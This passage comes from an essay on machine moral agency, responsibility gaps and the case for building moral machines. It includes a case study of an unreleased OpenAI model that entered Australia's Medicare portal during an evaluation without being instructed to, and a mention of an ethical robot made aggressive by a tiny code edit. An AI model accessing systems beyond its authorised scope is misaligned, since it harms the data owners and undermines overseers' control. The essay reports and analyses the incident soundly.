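Floridi replies that people always choose a level for a purpose, and that they must justify that purpose. The manufacturer's wish to avoid complaints would be a poor reason for choosing the customer's level. He also warns against assuming that a machine is not a moral agent merely because at some level we can trace its behaviour to its designer. Neuroscientists might one day explain human behaviour in similar detail, and by the same reasoning no human would be a moral agent either.

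The comparison with neuroscience is a good answer to people who dismiss a machine because it "only follows rules". The appeal to purposes is less successful. It excludes dishonest choices, but the nurse who needs to decide how far to rely on the robot and the programmer who needs to repair it both have good purposes, so their different verdicts are equally justified. Floridi can accept this, because he doesn't believe there is an answer independent of any level of abstraction. But most of us think the nurse is a moral agent whatever anyone's purpose in describing her, and his account doesn't support that claim about her any more than about the robot.

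Other authors have used the same tools to reach different conclusions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) applies levels of abstraction to distinguish human moral agents from computers. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles are also interactive, autonomous and adaptable. We would normally say that the octopus, not its tentacle, caught a crab, so something may meet the three conditions and be only part of an agent. Figà-Talamanca rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents comparable to human beings or other organisms.

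### Sullins's three conditions

The philosopher John Sullins proposed more demanding conditions in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. We must be unable to explain its behaviour without attributing to it a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

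Tolmeijer and colleagues note that these conditions partly overlap with Himma's, but Sullins judges them by the robot's behaviour and doesn't require consciousness. Menace would fail, since we can explain its play by counting beads and it has no responsibilities to anyone. The care robot that adjusts its waiting time is also easy to explain without attributing intentions to it. A more capable robot might notice that a resident was unusually confused, postpone its other tasks and stay with her until a nurse arrived. If we could explain this only by supposing that the robot was trying to look after her, it would come much closer to meeting Sullins's conditions.

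The word "only" makes the intention condition hard to apply. An engineer with enough time might explain the same behaviour through the robot's program, and the robot would then meet the condition for the nurse but not for the engineer. Sullins could answer that he means explanations people can actually use. His conditions would then also depend on the observer, though less than Floridi and Sanders's do, because hiding a simple device's code would not force people to explain its behaviour by intentions.

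Sullins also considers a comparison between an intelligent machine and a trained service dog, though he doesn't fully endorse it. Balogh (2019) argues that the comparison fails because a dog, unlike a robot, can have a place in a network of moral agents who share responsibility. This objection concerns Sullins's responsibility condition more than the other two. It also suggests that behaving like a carer may not be enough to have a carer's responsibilities.

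### Do language-model agents have free will?

Recent AI agents are harder to explain in terms of their programs than anything Floridi and Sanders discussed in 2004. They combine a language model with a memory, a planning component and software that carries out the plans. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that such agents have "functional free will". Drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List, he requires an entity with free will to act on intentions, have genuine alternatives and control its actions. His examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik.

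To argue that a system has intentions, Martela can appeal to Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes a short program to carry it out and revises the program if it fails. If it has wood and needs stone, we can predict that it will make a pickaxe. In practice, nobody could predict this by calculating the effects of the billions of numbers inside its language model. In a comment quoted in The Debrief, Martela says we need to assume that the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

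Voyager plausibly meets the condition about intentions in Dennett's sense. But its designers gave it its general aim of exploring and making new discoveries, and a defender of the standard account would add that even if attributing intentions to a system helps us predict it, that is not evidence that its states mean anything to it. Whether Voyager has intentions therefore depends on whether having them requires more than passing Dennett's test.

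Whether an agent meets the condition about alternatives depends on how we describe its situation. Suppose Voyager has enough material for either a pickaxe or a sword. A description of its goals and possessions leaves both options open, even if the exact state of the computer determines which one it will make. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says a system can meet the condition even if its underlying algorithm is deterministic, provided we have good reasons, when explaining its behaviour, to see it as choosing between possibilities. If we also have good reasons to see it as an intentional agent in control of its actions, he says it has free will in a "pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense".

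A critic could say that Voyager's alternatives exist only because our description leaves something out, just as Menace's moves look open to someone who cannot see into its boxes. But a complete description of a person's brain might also determine her next action, and compatibilists would say that she still chooses. To treat Voyager differently, the critic would have to show that people have several physically possible futures.

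Control requires that an agent's intentions cause its actions. An experimenter could test this by changing Voyager's task from making a pickaxe to building a shelter. If Voyager then collected different materials, its task would be controlling its behaviour. It would very probably pass, since its designers built it to write programs for its current task. But a washing machine also behaves differently when we select another programme, so this condition is informative only together with the other two.

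Martela examined only these two systems, although he considers his approach broadly applicable to others. Spitenik is imaginary and has whatever abilities he gives it, so only Voyager tests the argument against a real system. His conclusion is also limited to "functional" free will. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he does not try to settle whether we are "truly free".

Functional free will is not enough for moral agency. Voyager could choose freely between a pickaxe and a sword without any idea of right and wrong. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* adds in its headline that "we need to give it a moral compass", which would be unnecessary if free will already included one. A care agent built like Voyager might set its own goals and still fail to notice that a resident's confusion matters morally, so it would also need the moral competence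 that researchers are trying to test.

Some philosophers doubt that language models are agents. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* responds to Floridi's more recent claim that systems like ChatGPT are agents without intelligence. She denies that they lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents, because she thinks something must be "up to" an agent. On this view, being interactive, autonomous and adaptable would not be enough to make the care robot an agent. We would also have to ask whether it is up to the robot when to report a refusal.

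### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, which avoids the choice between standard and functional accounts. In a care home, these practices include giving someone a task, asking for an explanation, accepting an apology and punishing misconduct. The staff could reasonably include the robot in some of these but not others. They might give it the task of reporting refusals and require it to explain each report, because this could make residents safer. They might not let it apologise for a mistake, because an apology from something that may feel no regret could mislead the resident. They would have little reason to punish it if repairing it worked better.

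This approach lets people make decisions without first agreeing on a theory of agency, and without having to accept or reject the machine as a whole. But it can't entirely avoid questions about the machine's nature. Whether the robot's apology would mislead anyone depends on whether the robot can regret something, and whether its explanations are useful depends on whether they describe what actually caused the report. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal helps more as a way to identify which facts about machines matter for a decision than as a replacement for studying them.

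De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021), in *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?*, shift the focus further from the machine by treating agency as arising through interaction. They recommend studying the "ethical human-machine system" instead of an isolated ethical machine, partly because people can easily modify a robot with ethical rules so that it follows unethical ones. In the care home, we would ask whether the robot, the nurses and the reporting procedure together treat residents well. This is a sensible question for a manager, but we could answer it without knowing whether the robot contributes as an agent or as a tool.

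### Is the dispute only about words?

One way to find out is to stop using the phrase "moral agent" and see what the two sides still disagree about. Floridi and Sanders and most defenders of the standard account agree that the care robot can cause serious harm, that it may act in ways its programmers did not foresee, and that blaming it would be pointless. Even Johnson, who denies that computers can be moral agents, accepts that artefacts have a kind of agency. In *AI, Agency and Responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) distinguish the causal agency of artefacts from the intentional agency of humans, and use both to explain the software in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

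Much of this dispute is therefore about what "moral agent" means. The standard notion, as Brey (2014) describes it, includes responsibility, which Floridi and Sanders don't attribute to a simple learning program. They use the term more broadly, and the two sides could avoid some confusion by using different terms.

Floridi and Véliz still disagree about whether an action can be morally evil when there is no mind behind it. Floridi thinks it can, and points out that a consequentialist could count human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings, intentions or knowledge. Véliz denies that such zombies could be moral agents. Her view implies that a robot's failure to report a refusal is bad for the resident in the way a flood is, and that only people can have done wrong. On Floridi's view, the failure is itself a moral evil and the robot is its source.

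The dispute is about more than the definition of "moral agent" when functional theorists claim that machines can meet the traditional conditions. Sullins and Martela argue that a machine's behaviour and organisation can justify attributing intentions or choices to it, which Keshet denies for language models. If functional theorists could also show that understanding a moral reason consists in responding to it appropriately across many cases, a machine without feelings might understand why a resident's refusal matters, but if understanding requires experience, no improvement in the machine's behaviour would be enough.

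## Who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm

Floridi would call a care robot a moral agent, but even he thinks blaming one would be ridiculous. If a resident falls ill because the robot waited too long to report a refused tablet, any blame must therefore go to people, but it may be unfair to blame any of them. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

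### How learning reduces control

Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, somebody usually has this control. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

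A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes the rules it acts on. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting times will approach the best possible, but can't predict what it will do on a particular morning. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it will make some errors that even a better programmer could not have prevented.

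The care robot that adjusts its own waiting time creates the same difficulty. After the nurse marks three reports as unnecessary, the robot's wait has grown from 240 minutes to about 319. Suppose a resident then refuses a critical tablet and falls ill after five hours. The programmer never chose 319 minutes, the nurse gave honest feedback on three harmless refusals, and the manager followed the manual.

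Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the loss and blames no one. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in ordinary life. He considers giving up these machines unrealistic, so he concludes that society must address the responsibility gap in its moral practice and law.

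### A war crime without a criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a stricter conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks who could be responsible:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control the choices of a system that learns.
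- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer who orders artillery fire does. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine whom it kills.
- The machine would have to be able to suffer before anyone could punish it, and Sparrow believes that no machine ever will be.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death. He holds that enemies deserve at least this much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He allows for occasional accidents, but concludes that it would be unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for its killings. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the growing speed of combat to remove humans from the decision.

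His argument depends on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems false even for people. If a gang leader persuades an adult to commit a robbery, the robber acts autonomously, but the leader still shares the blame.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to deserve punishment. He thinks this makes it hard to say who is responsible for the deaths they cause. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same example to argue the opposite, since most of us would blame the officer who armed the child. This judgement is more plausible, because the officer knew a child might shoot the wrong people.

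### Responsibility for taking a risk

According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, people are responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, made their own decision to do so, and knew or should have known what might happen. They can be responsible even if they had no control when the harm happened. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure can't steer away from a cyclist, but he knew of the risk when he decided to drive.

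The care robot's designers could similarly have foreseen that a waiting time with no upper limit would eventually be too long for a critical medicine. They are responsible for leaving out the limit, even though nobody foresaw a waiting time of 319 minutes. The care home may also be negligent if it used the robot for critical medicines without asking how long it might wait.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did on a particular day. The two do differ, but we routinely blame negligent people for the results of their negligence even when they could not have predicted the details.

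Some of the responsibility gap remains, because perhaps nobody is responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Its size depends on how specific the foresight must be. Everyone who uses software knows that something might go wrong, but that is too vague to make them responsible for every failure. A designer who foresees that the robot might wait too long when the medicine is critical knows enough to do something about it.

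### Shared responsibility and responsibility in advance

Sometimes several people are responsible for a harm, and it is hard to work out their shares. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made matters worse. The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap because there are people to blame, even if we can't tell exactly how much blame each of them deserves.

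An organisation might be responsible even when no individual in it is. Suppose one team at the robot's manufacturer tested the learning rule only with vitamins, and another team, reasonably assuming that the tests covered everything, sold the robot for use with all medicines. Checking whether the tests covered every medicine may have been no employee's job, but the company could have assigned it to someone. Holding the company responsible identifies who should explain, pay compensation and change the procedure, though it doesn't show the resident's family which person made the mistake.

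Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The officer's consent reduces Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer. A general who will have to answer for every killing also has a reason to be careful about which robots to deploy. But agreeing to bear the consequences of an action is different from being to blame for it. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan may have to repay the bank even though the friend is the one who defaulted.

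### Does every harm need someone to blame?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also questions whether a responsibility gap would matter. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but a programmer can correct the robot's waiting time without being punished. Blame is also meant to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can do too.

The point about prevention is convincing for faults that people have already found, but companies may still need the threat of a penalty to look for faults before they cause harm. The comparison with a funeral is weaker, because relatives don't learn from a funeral who made the decision and why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. Even when nobody deserves punishment, the people who built and used the machine may owe the relatives an explanation.

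### When the nearest person takes the blame

People often blame someone for the harm whether or not that person had much control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

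One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the aircraft's nose when he should have lowered it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Airbus had already begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots' errors.

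Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet long periods of automated flight make pilots less attentive and weaken their skills, so they are badly prepared for an emergency.

She found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's ordinary emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. But the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver, who was shown on video looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

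Elish claims only that these operators received more of the blame than their control over the system justified, not that they did nothing wrong. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public learned of them. If she is right that the operator is most exposed to blame just after a dramatic accident, the nurse who marked three of the care robot's reports as unnecessary would be at greatest risk in the first few days.

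### Experiments on blaming people and machines

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews experiments on these reactions, in which psychologists described the same harmful act to different people and varied who performed it. In many experiments, people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when a partly automated car and its driver both failed to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blamed the driver most. Nobody has yet explained the reversal, and most of the evidence is about cars, but the blame placed on drivers fits what Elish found in the news.

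Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 195 students about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless it is diverted towards one. The decision-maker was either a railway worker or an artificial intelligence program, and either diverted the trolley or did nothing. The students blamed the program more than the worker, with average ratings of 43.97 and 31.63 on a 100-point scale. They also rated the program's behaviour as less moral, but not as more wrong or less permissible. Whether the trolley was diverted made no significant difference to any rating.

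In a second experiment, 194 other students read about a human or machine that could save the five people only by pushing someone off a footbridge. This time, the students judged humans and machines alike, and they rated pushing as less moral than doing nothing, with average ratings of 37.52 and 63.77. A third experiment, with the remaining 237 participants, produced the same pattern. Other researchers have found that people judge a robot less harshly than a human for sacrificing one person to save several, or that they judge both equally, so people do not always blame machines more.

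These ratings measure what people think about a machine, not whether it is an agent. The students rated the program differently in the trolley and footbridge stories, although nothing in the stories made it more of an agent in one than in the other. Some students may also have blamed the program as a way of blaming the people who made it, and a single scale can't separate the two. Bonnefon and colleagues say they have nothing to contribute to the philosophical debate about machine agency. The experiments are more useful for predicting whom a jury or the public will blame after an accident, and whether that blame is likely to be unfair.

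### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold its own legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to pay damages. Legal personhood is separate from moral agency. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't do wrong, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without supposing that it makes choices. Enslaved adults were moral agents, although the law treated them as property. A legislature could therefore give or refuse a care robot legal personhood without establishing whether the robot is a moral agent.

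In a nonbinding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a future status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. In an open letter in 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected that the idea overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that existing forms of personhood did not fit robots, because treating them like natural persons would give them human rights, and treating them like companies would require human beings behind them to represent and direct them. The Commission did not propose the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

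The strongest practical reason for electronic personhood was that it would give victims someone to claim against. But a robot has only the money people give it, and compulsory insurance could compensate victims without making the robot a person. Personhood also wouldn't close the gap in blame, because the robot would deserve no more blame than before.

Current European law places duties on people and organisations instead. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and design it so that humans can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor it and give the people who oversee it the competence, training and authority they need. This last duty could reduce the danger Elish describes if employers take it seriously, because a nurse with no time to check the robot's reports would not be providing the oversight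 the law requires. But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act does not itself give injured people a right to compensation.

The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, does provide for compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This addresses the case of Matthias's lift almost directly, although his executive would probably get nothing, because the directive covers injury, property damage and data loss but not a missed business deal. EU countries have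 until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill from 2025 also proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient. A law can't settle whether a machine feels anything, though it can settle whether the machine may own property.

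### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

During an evaluation in June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not access any personal health records. The case is a good test of the responsibility gap because nobody had told the model to enter the portal.

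OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the Australian Parliament's committee on artificial intelligence on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the dates of the breach and the notification. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) report more of his answers.

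| Act or omission | What OpenAI could control | Kwon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model accessed the portal on 18 June | The conditions of the test, but not each step the model took | He apologised and said that it should not have happened |
| OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September | When to tell the government | The company had wanted to understand more of the facts, but should have told those affected much sooner |
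| OpenAI sent the notice to a publicly available e-mail address | Whom to tell | In future, it would make sure to go through the right channels |

There is no responsibility gap for the late notice, because people at OpenAI knew by August what had happened and could have told the government at any time. The delay was serious because, as Kwon agreed, the agency that runs Medicare might never have discovered the breach by itself.

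Responsibility for the access itself is less clear. Matthias would point out that OpenAI could not have predicted this particular step. But a developer that lets an agent search the internet for answers can foresee that it may enter somewhere without permission, much as the driver with epilepsy can foresee a seizure. Kwon announced more monitoring of new models during training, which suggests that OpenAI could have done more. Whether the company was negligent also depends on whether a careful developer would have taken such precautions in June.

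Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. This may be sensible advice, since other people could use agents to attack those sites deliberately, but weak security does not make an organisation responsible for the harm an agent causes it.

The breach became public months after it happened. Kwon, a senior executive, answered for OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined to appear. In Elish's main cases, by contrast, the blame fell on a nearby operator. By apologising, Kwon accepted a responsibility like the one Champagne and Tonkens describe, but he did so afterwards and on behalf of a company. His apology does not show that he was personally to blame, or which employees were. The Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law.

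## Whether machines that reason about morality should be built

Whether a machine should make moral decisions is a separate question from which people are responsible for the harm it causes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that machine ethicists have never justified building such agents. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about the morality of a situation without a human's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They leave open whether anyone could build one, but reject all seven of the reasons they examine for trying.

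| Reason for building moral machines | Objection |
|---|---|
| They are inevitable | Robots will work in hospitals and armies, but people can keep the moral decisions there for themselves |
| They would prevent harm | Engineers already prevent harm with guards, sensors and limits on where people use a machine |
| Robots are becoming too complex to predict | People can confine an unpredictable machine to settings where its surprises do no damage |
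| The public would trust them | It is unclear whom or what the public should trust, and unpredictability undermines trust |
| They would refuse immoral requests | It is often unclear what is immoral, and a refusal restricts the user's freedom |
| They would reason better than people | "Better" assumes a standard of moral truth that we may not have |
| Building them would teach us about morality | People don't reason by the ethical theories that programmers would put into the machine |

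Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that machine ethicists must now give better reasons for building machines that reason about morality. Until that happens, they argue, policymakers should impose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, though academics could continue to study them.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons and Winfield. They all consider the research worthwhile but disagree about most of the seven reasons, and Winfield rejects several. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend moral machines more fully, but only for certain purposes and settings.

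### Which tasks give a machine a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can hurt people, but we only train it to be gentle and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator still makes the decision.

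The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies in Poulsen and colleagues that the example of Corti proves little, because the system does only part of the job. A system that ran the whole emergency line would have to decide who gets an ambulance, since handing over a complete task includes handing over its moral part. The Andersons similarly say that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are inevitable.

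According to *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021), Formosa and Ryan accept that most machines don't need moral reasoning but think that some do, because a self-driving car may have to brake before anyone could intervene. Sison and Redín reply that somebody chose to put the car on the road and that a legislature could forbid it. They are right, so machines that reason about morality are not inevitable. But if people fully automate a task that has a moral side, somebody must decide how the machine will handle that side.

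A programmer can do the moral reasoning for a machine. Alejandro Rosas, another co-author of Poulsen and colleagues, points out that a cash machine treats customers honestly without representing honesty, because its designers worked out the few rules it needs. He thinks a care robot with a limited job could work the same way. In his view, a machine needs moral reasoning of its own only when it can learn facts about any subject and act freely on them. Such a machine would discover what hurts people, so it would be unwise to build it without teaching it that hurting them is bad.

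Rosas's argument is also the best answer to the objection about complexity. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, and that this is harmless because it only plays Go. But AlphaGo loses nothing by being confined to Go, whereas a household robot that could handle only the situations its developers had foreseen would be much less useful. We might still decide that the extra safety is worth the lost usefulness.

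### Safe machines and machines that reason

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if machine ethicists only want to prevent injuries, they should call their machines safe robots, not moral ones. A lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people, but people don't think the lift needs morals. The word "moral" encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them.

In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa replies with an example in which safety is not enough. A robot feeds a seriously ill woman without hurting her, and she decides, with sound judgement, to stop eating. If the robot keeps feeding her, it is as safe as before but arguably wrongs her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can hardly dismiss this case, because they also say that ethics is more than safety.

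But the example doesn't show that the robot has to reason about morality, since a designer could add a rule that it must stop when a competent patient refuses food. Cave and colleagues (2019) have useful terms for this difference, which Herzog (2021) reports in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*. "Ethically aligned machines" act in line with the interests and values of the people concerned, and "machines capable of ethical reasoning" run processes meant to solve ethical problems. Fossa's patient might meet any of three robots:

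| Robot | What it does when she refuses food | Who weighs her autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Continues to feed her without injuring her | Nobody |
| Ethically aligned | Follows a rule to stop when a competent patient refuses | The designer, in advance |
| Capable of ethical reasoning | Considers how clearly she refused and whether she seems confused, then stops or calls a nurse | The robot, at the time |

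Van Wynsberghe and Robbins write as though a safe robot were the only alternative to a reasoning one. Their position would be stronger if they recommended the aligned robot, which resembles Moor's implicit ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan interpret them in roughly this way and say that nobody disputes the value of such machines.

A machine that reasons about morality may also behave worse than one that doesn't. Formosa and Ryan describe a car with the explicit aim of maximising happiness. When a crash is unavoidable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They think someone could probably build a simple version today, and they count it as an artificial moral agent, though a "simplistic and unnuanced" one. The car would hit one road worker in a marked-off lane to spare two people who had run across a motorway. Whether or not that is the right choice,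 the car would have ignored how each person came to be on the road, which most of us consider relevant.

Adam Poulsen proposes combining safety with moral reasoning and always giving safety priority. He describes a wheelchair that normally steers itself but lets an impatient user take over, because independence matters to that user. If the user is about to hit something, the wheelchair takes back control. Giving safety priority answers the worry that moral reasoning would make machines more dangerous. However, putting safety first is a moral judgement, and some users would rather risk hitting a doorframe than give up steering for themselves.

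### Trust and misuse

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish what the public accepts from what is morally acceptable. Many people accept an app that tracks their location, but that doesn't make the tracking right. Poulsen cites a study with 102 participants that found a care robot acceptable and usable when it adapted to each user's values. Under Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction, this result suggests that people might welcome such a robot, but it doesn't show that they would be right to rely on it.

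Winfield doubts that moral reasoning would increase trust, and noted in 2019 that nobody had run field trials to test this. He thinks an elderly woman should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. If the robot then did what it had told her, she might come to trust it because it was predictable, not because it was ethical. This seems a better way to build trust than moral reasoning, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want developers to open their algorithms to scrutiny, could accept it.

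They are less convincing when they call it inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. We can't predict everything a good nurse will do, but we trust her because we know what she is trying to achieve. They accept this about people but don't explain why it could never be true of machines, though the difficulty there is finding out what a machine's aims are.

To show how hard it is to prevent immoral use, van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner. Her car tests her breath and won't start. This example counts at least as much against fixed rules as against moral reasoning. *Artificial Moral Agents: Should Machines Take Ethical Responsibility?* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reports Formosa and Ryan's reply that a car able to judge the situation would be better than a "dumb car". But the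 car would need to know that she was in danger, and any drunk driver could claim to be. Poulsen, who favours moral machines elsewhere, would never give a breathalyser moral reasoning, because either choice could get somebody killed.

Another of their examples is an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. The philosopher Erica Neely argues in Poulsen and colleagues that the right response depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, as a grabbing tool would. One that looks after his health with his consent should probably refuse, unless he is in palliative care, where his enjoyment may matter more than the harm to his liver. Much of the moral question is therefore settled when someone decides what the robot is for and the man consents to it. Neely still thinks preventing misuse is a bad reason to build moral machines, since almost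 any object can be misused.

### Better reasoning and better understanding

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints, but a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that machines could be better than us only if there were moral truths and we could know them. This asks too much, because we can say that a judge who refuses bribes is better than one who takes them even if we haven't settled whether moral truths exist independently of us. Rosas thinks that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimum that machines should share with us. Formosa and Ryan add that there is broad agreement on the rules of war and the principles of bioethics.

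This agreement does not extend to the hard cases, where we would most want a superior reasoner. Winfield says his own experiments, in which a robot faced a balanced dilemma, showed that it is a fallacy to think robots resolve dilemmas better than people. Lazar takes a more favourable view of the best language models, but these are very different machines from Winfield's robot.

On the last of the seven reasons, van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that we would learn little from a utilitarian program about human psychology, which is strongly influenced by emotion and by irrelevant details of a situation. We can still learn something about ethics by building machines that reason about morality. The Andersons' GenEth, for example, makes ethicists notice when their verdicts conflict. But this is a reason to build prototypes in laboratories, which the proposed moratorium would allow, not to sell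 them.

### Risks of using moral machines too early

Herzog also accepts laboratory research, but argues that companies will sell moral machines before anyone understands morality well enough to build good ones. In one of his thought experiments, a chief executive buys a "moral replica", software that makes decisions by her moral code. It raises her "moral efficiency", the number of moral decisions she can make in a given time. Rivals who can't afford a replica fall behind. The replica also never objects, whereas a human manager might refuse an order to conceal a safety fault. This loss of dissent is more worrying, because it would remain even if everyone could afford a replica.

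Herzog's other thought experiment is a "moral calculator", which gives advice and reasons but doesn't act. Ordinary calculators seem to have done little harm to mathematics, and he cites evidence that pupils taught with them can become better at mental arithmetic. But ordinary calculators give correct answers, while a moral calculator would be based on a partial or mistaken view of ethics. People under pressure to work quickly would adopt its conclusions without checking them, and might gradually stop using arguments that it couldn't handle.

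This differs from moral deskilling, an idea van Wynsberghe and Robbins take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will become worse at making them. Poulsen compares that worry to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, and Neely says she owns a calculator but still does some arithmetic herself. These replies show that people don't always lose a skill when they get a tool for it. They don't answer Herzog, because a moral adviser supplies thoughts of its own instead of just storing its owner's, as a notebook does. Herzog admits that his prediction is speculative.

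Attackers can also change a robot's moral rules. Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by altering less than one line of its code. Any robot can be hacked, but Winfield considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because so much of their behavior depends on a few rules.

Another objection is that it might be wrong to use moral machines as servants. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple moral machine, such as their utilitarian car, would have no important moral status. They suggest that a conscious machine with free will might be better off existing in a world with robot slavery than not existing. This is a poor defence, since we would not excuse someone who had a child in order to enslave it on the grounds that the child would otherwise not exist.

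### How the debate stands

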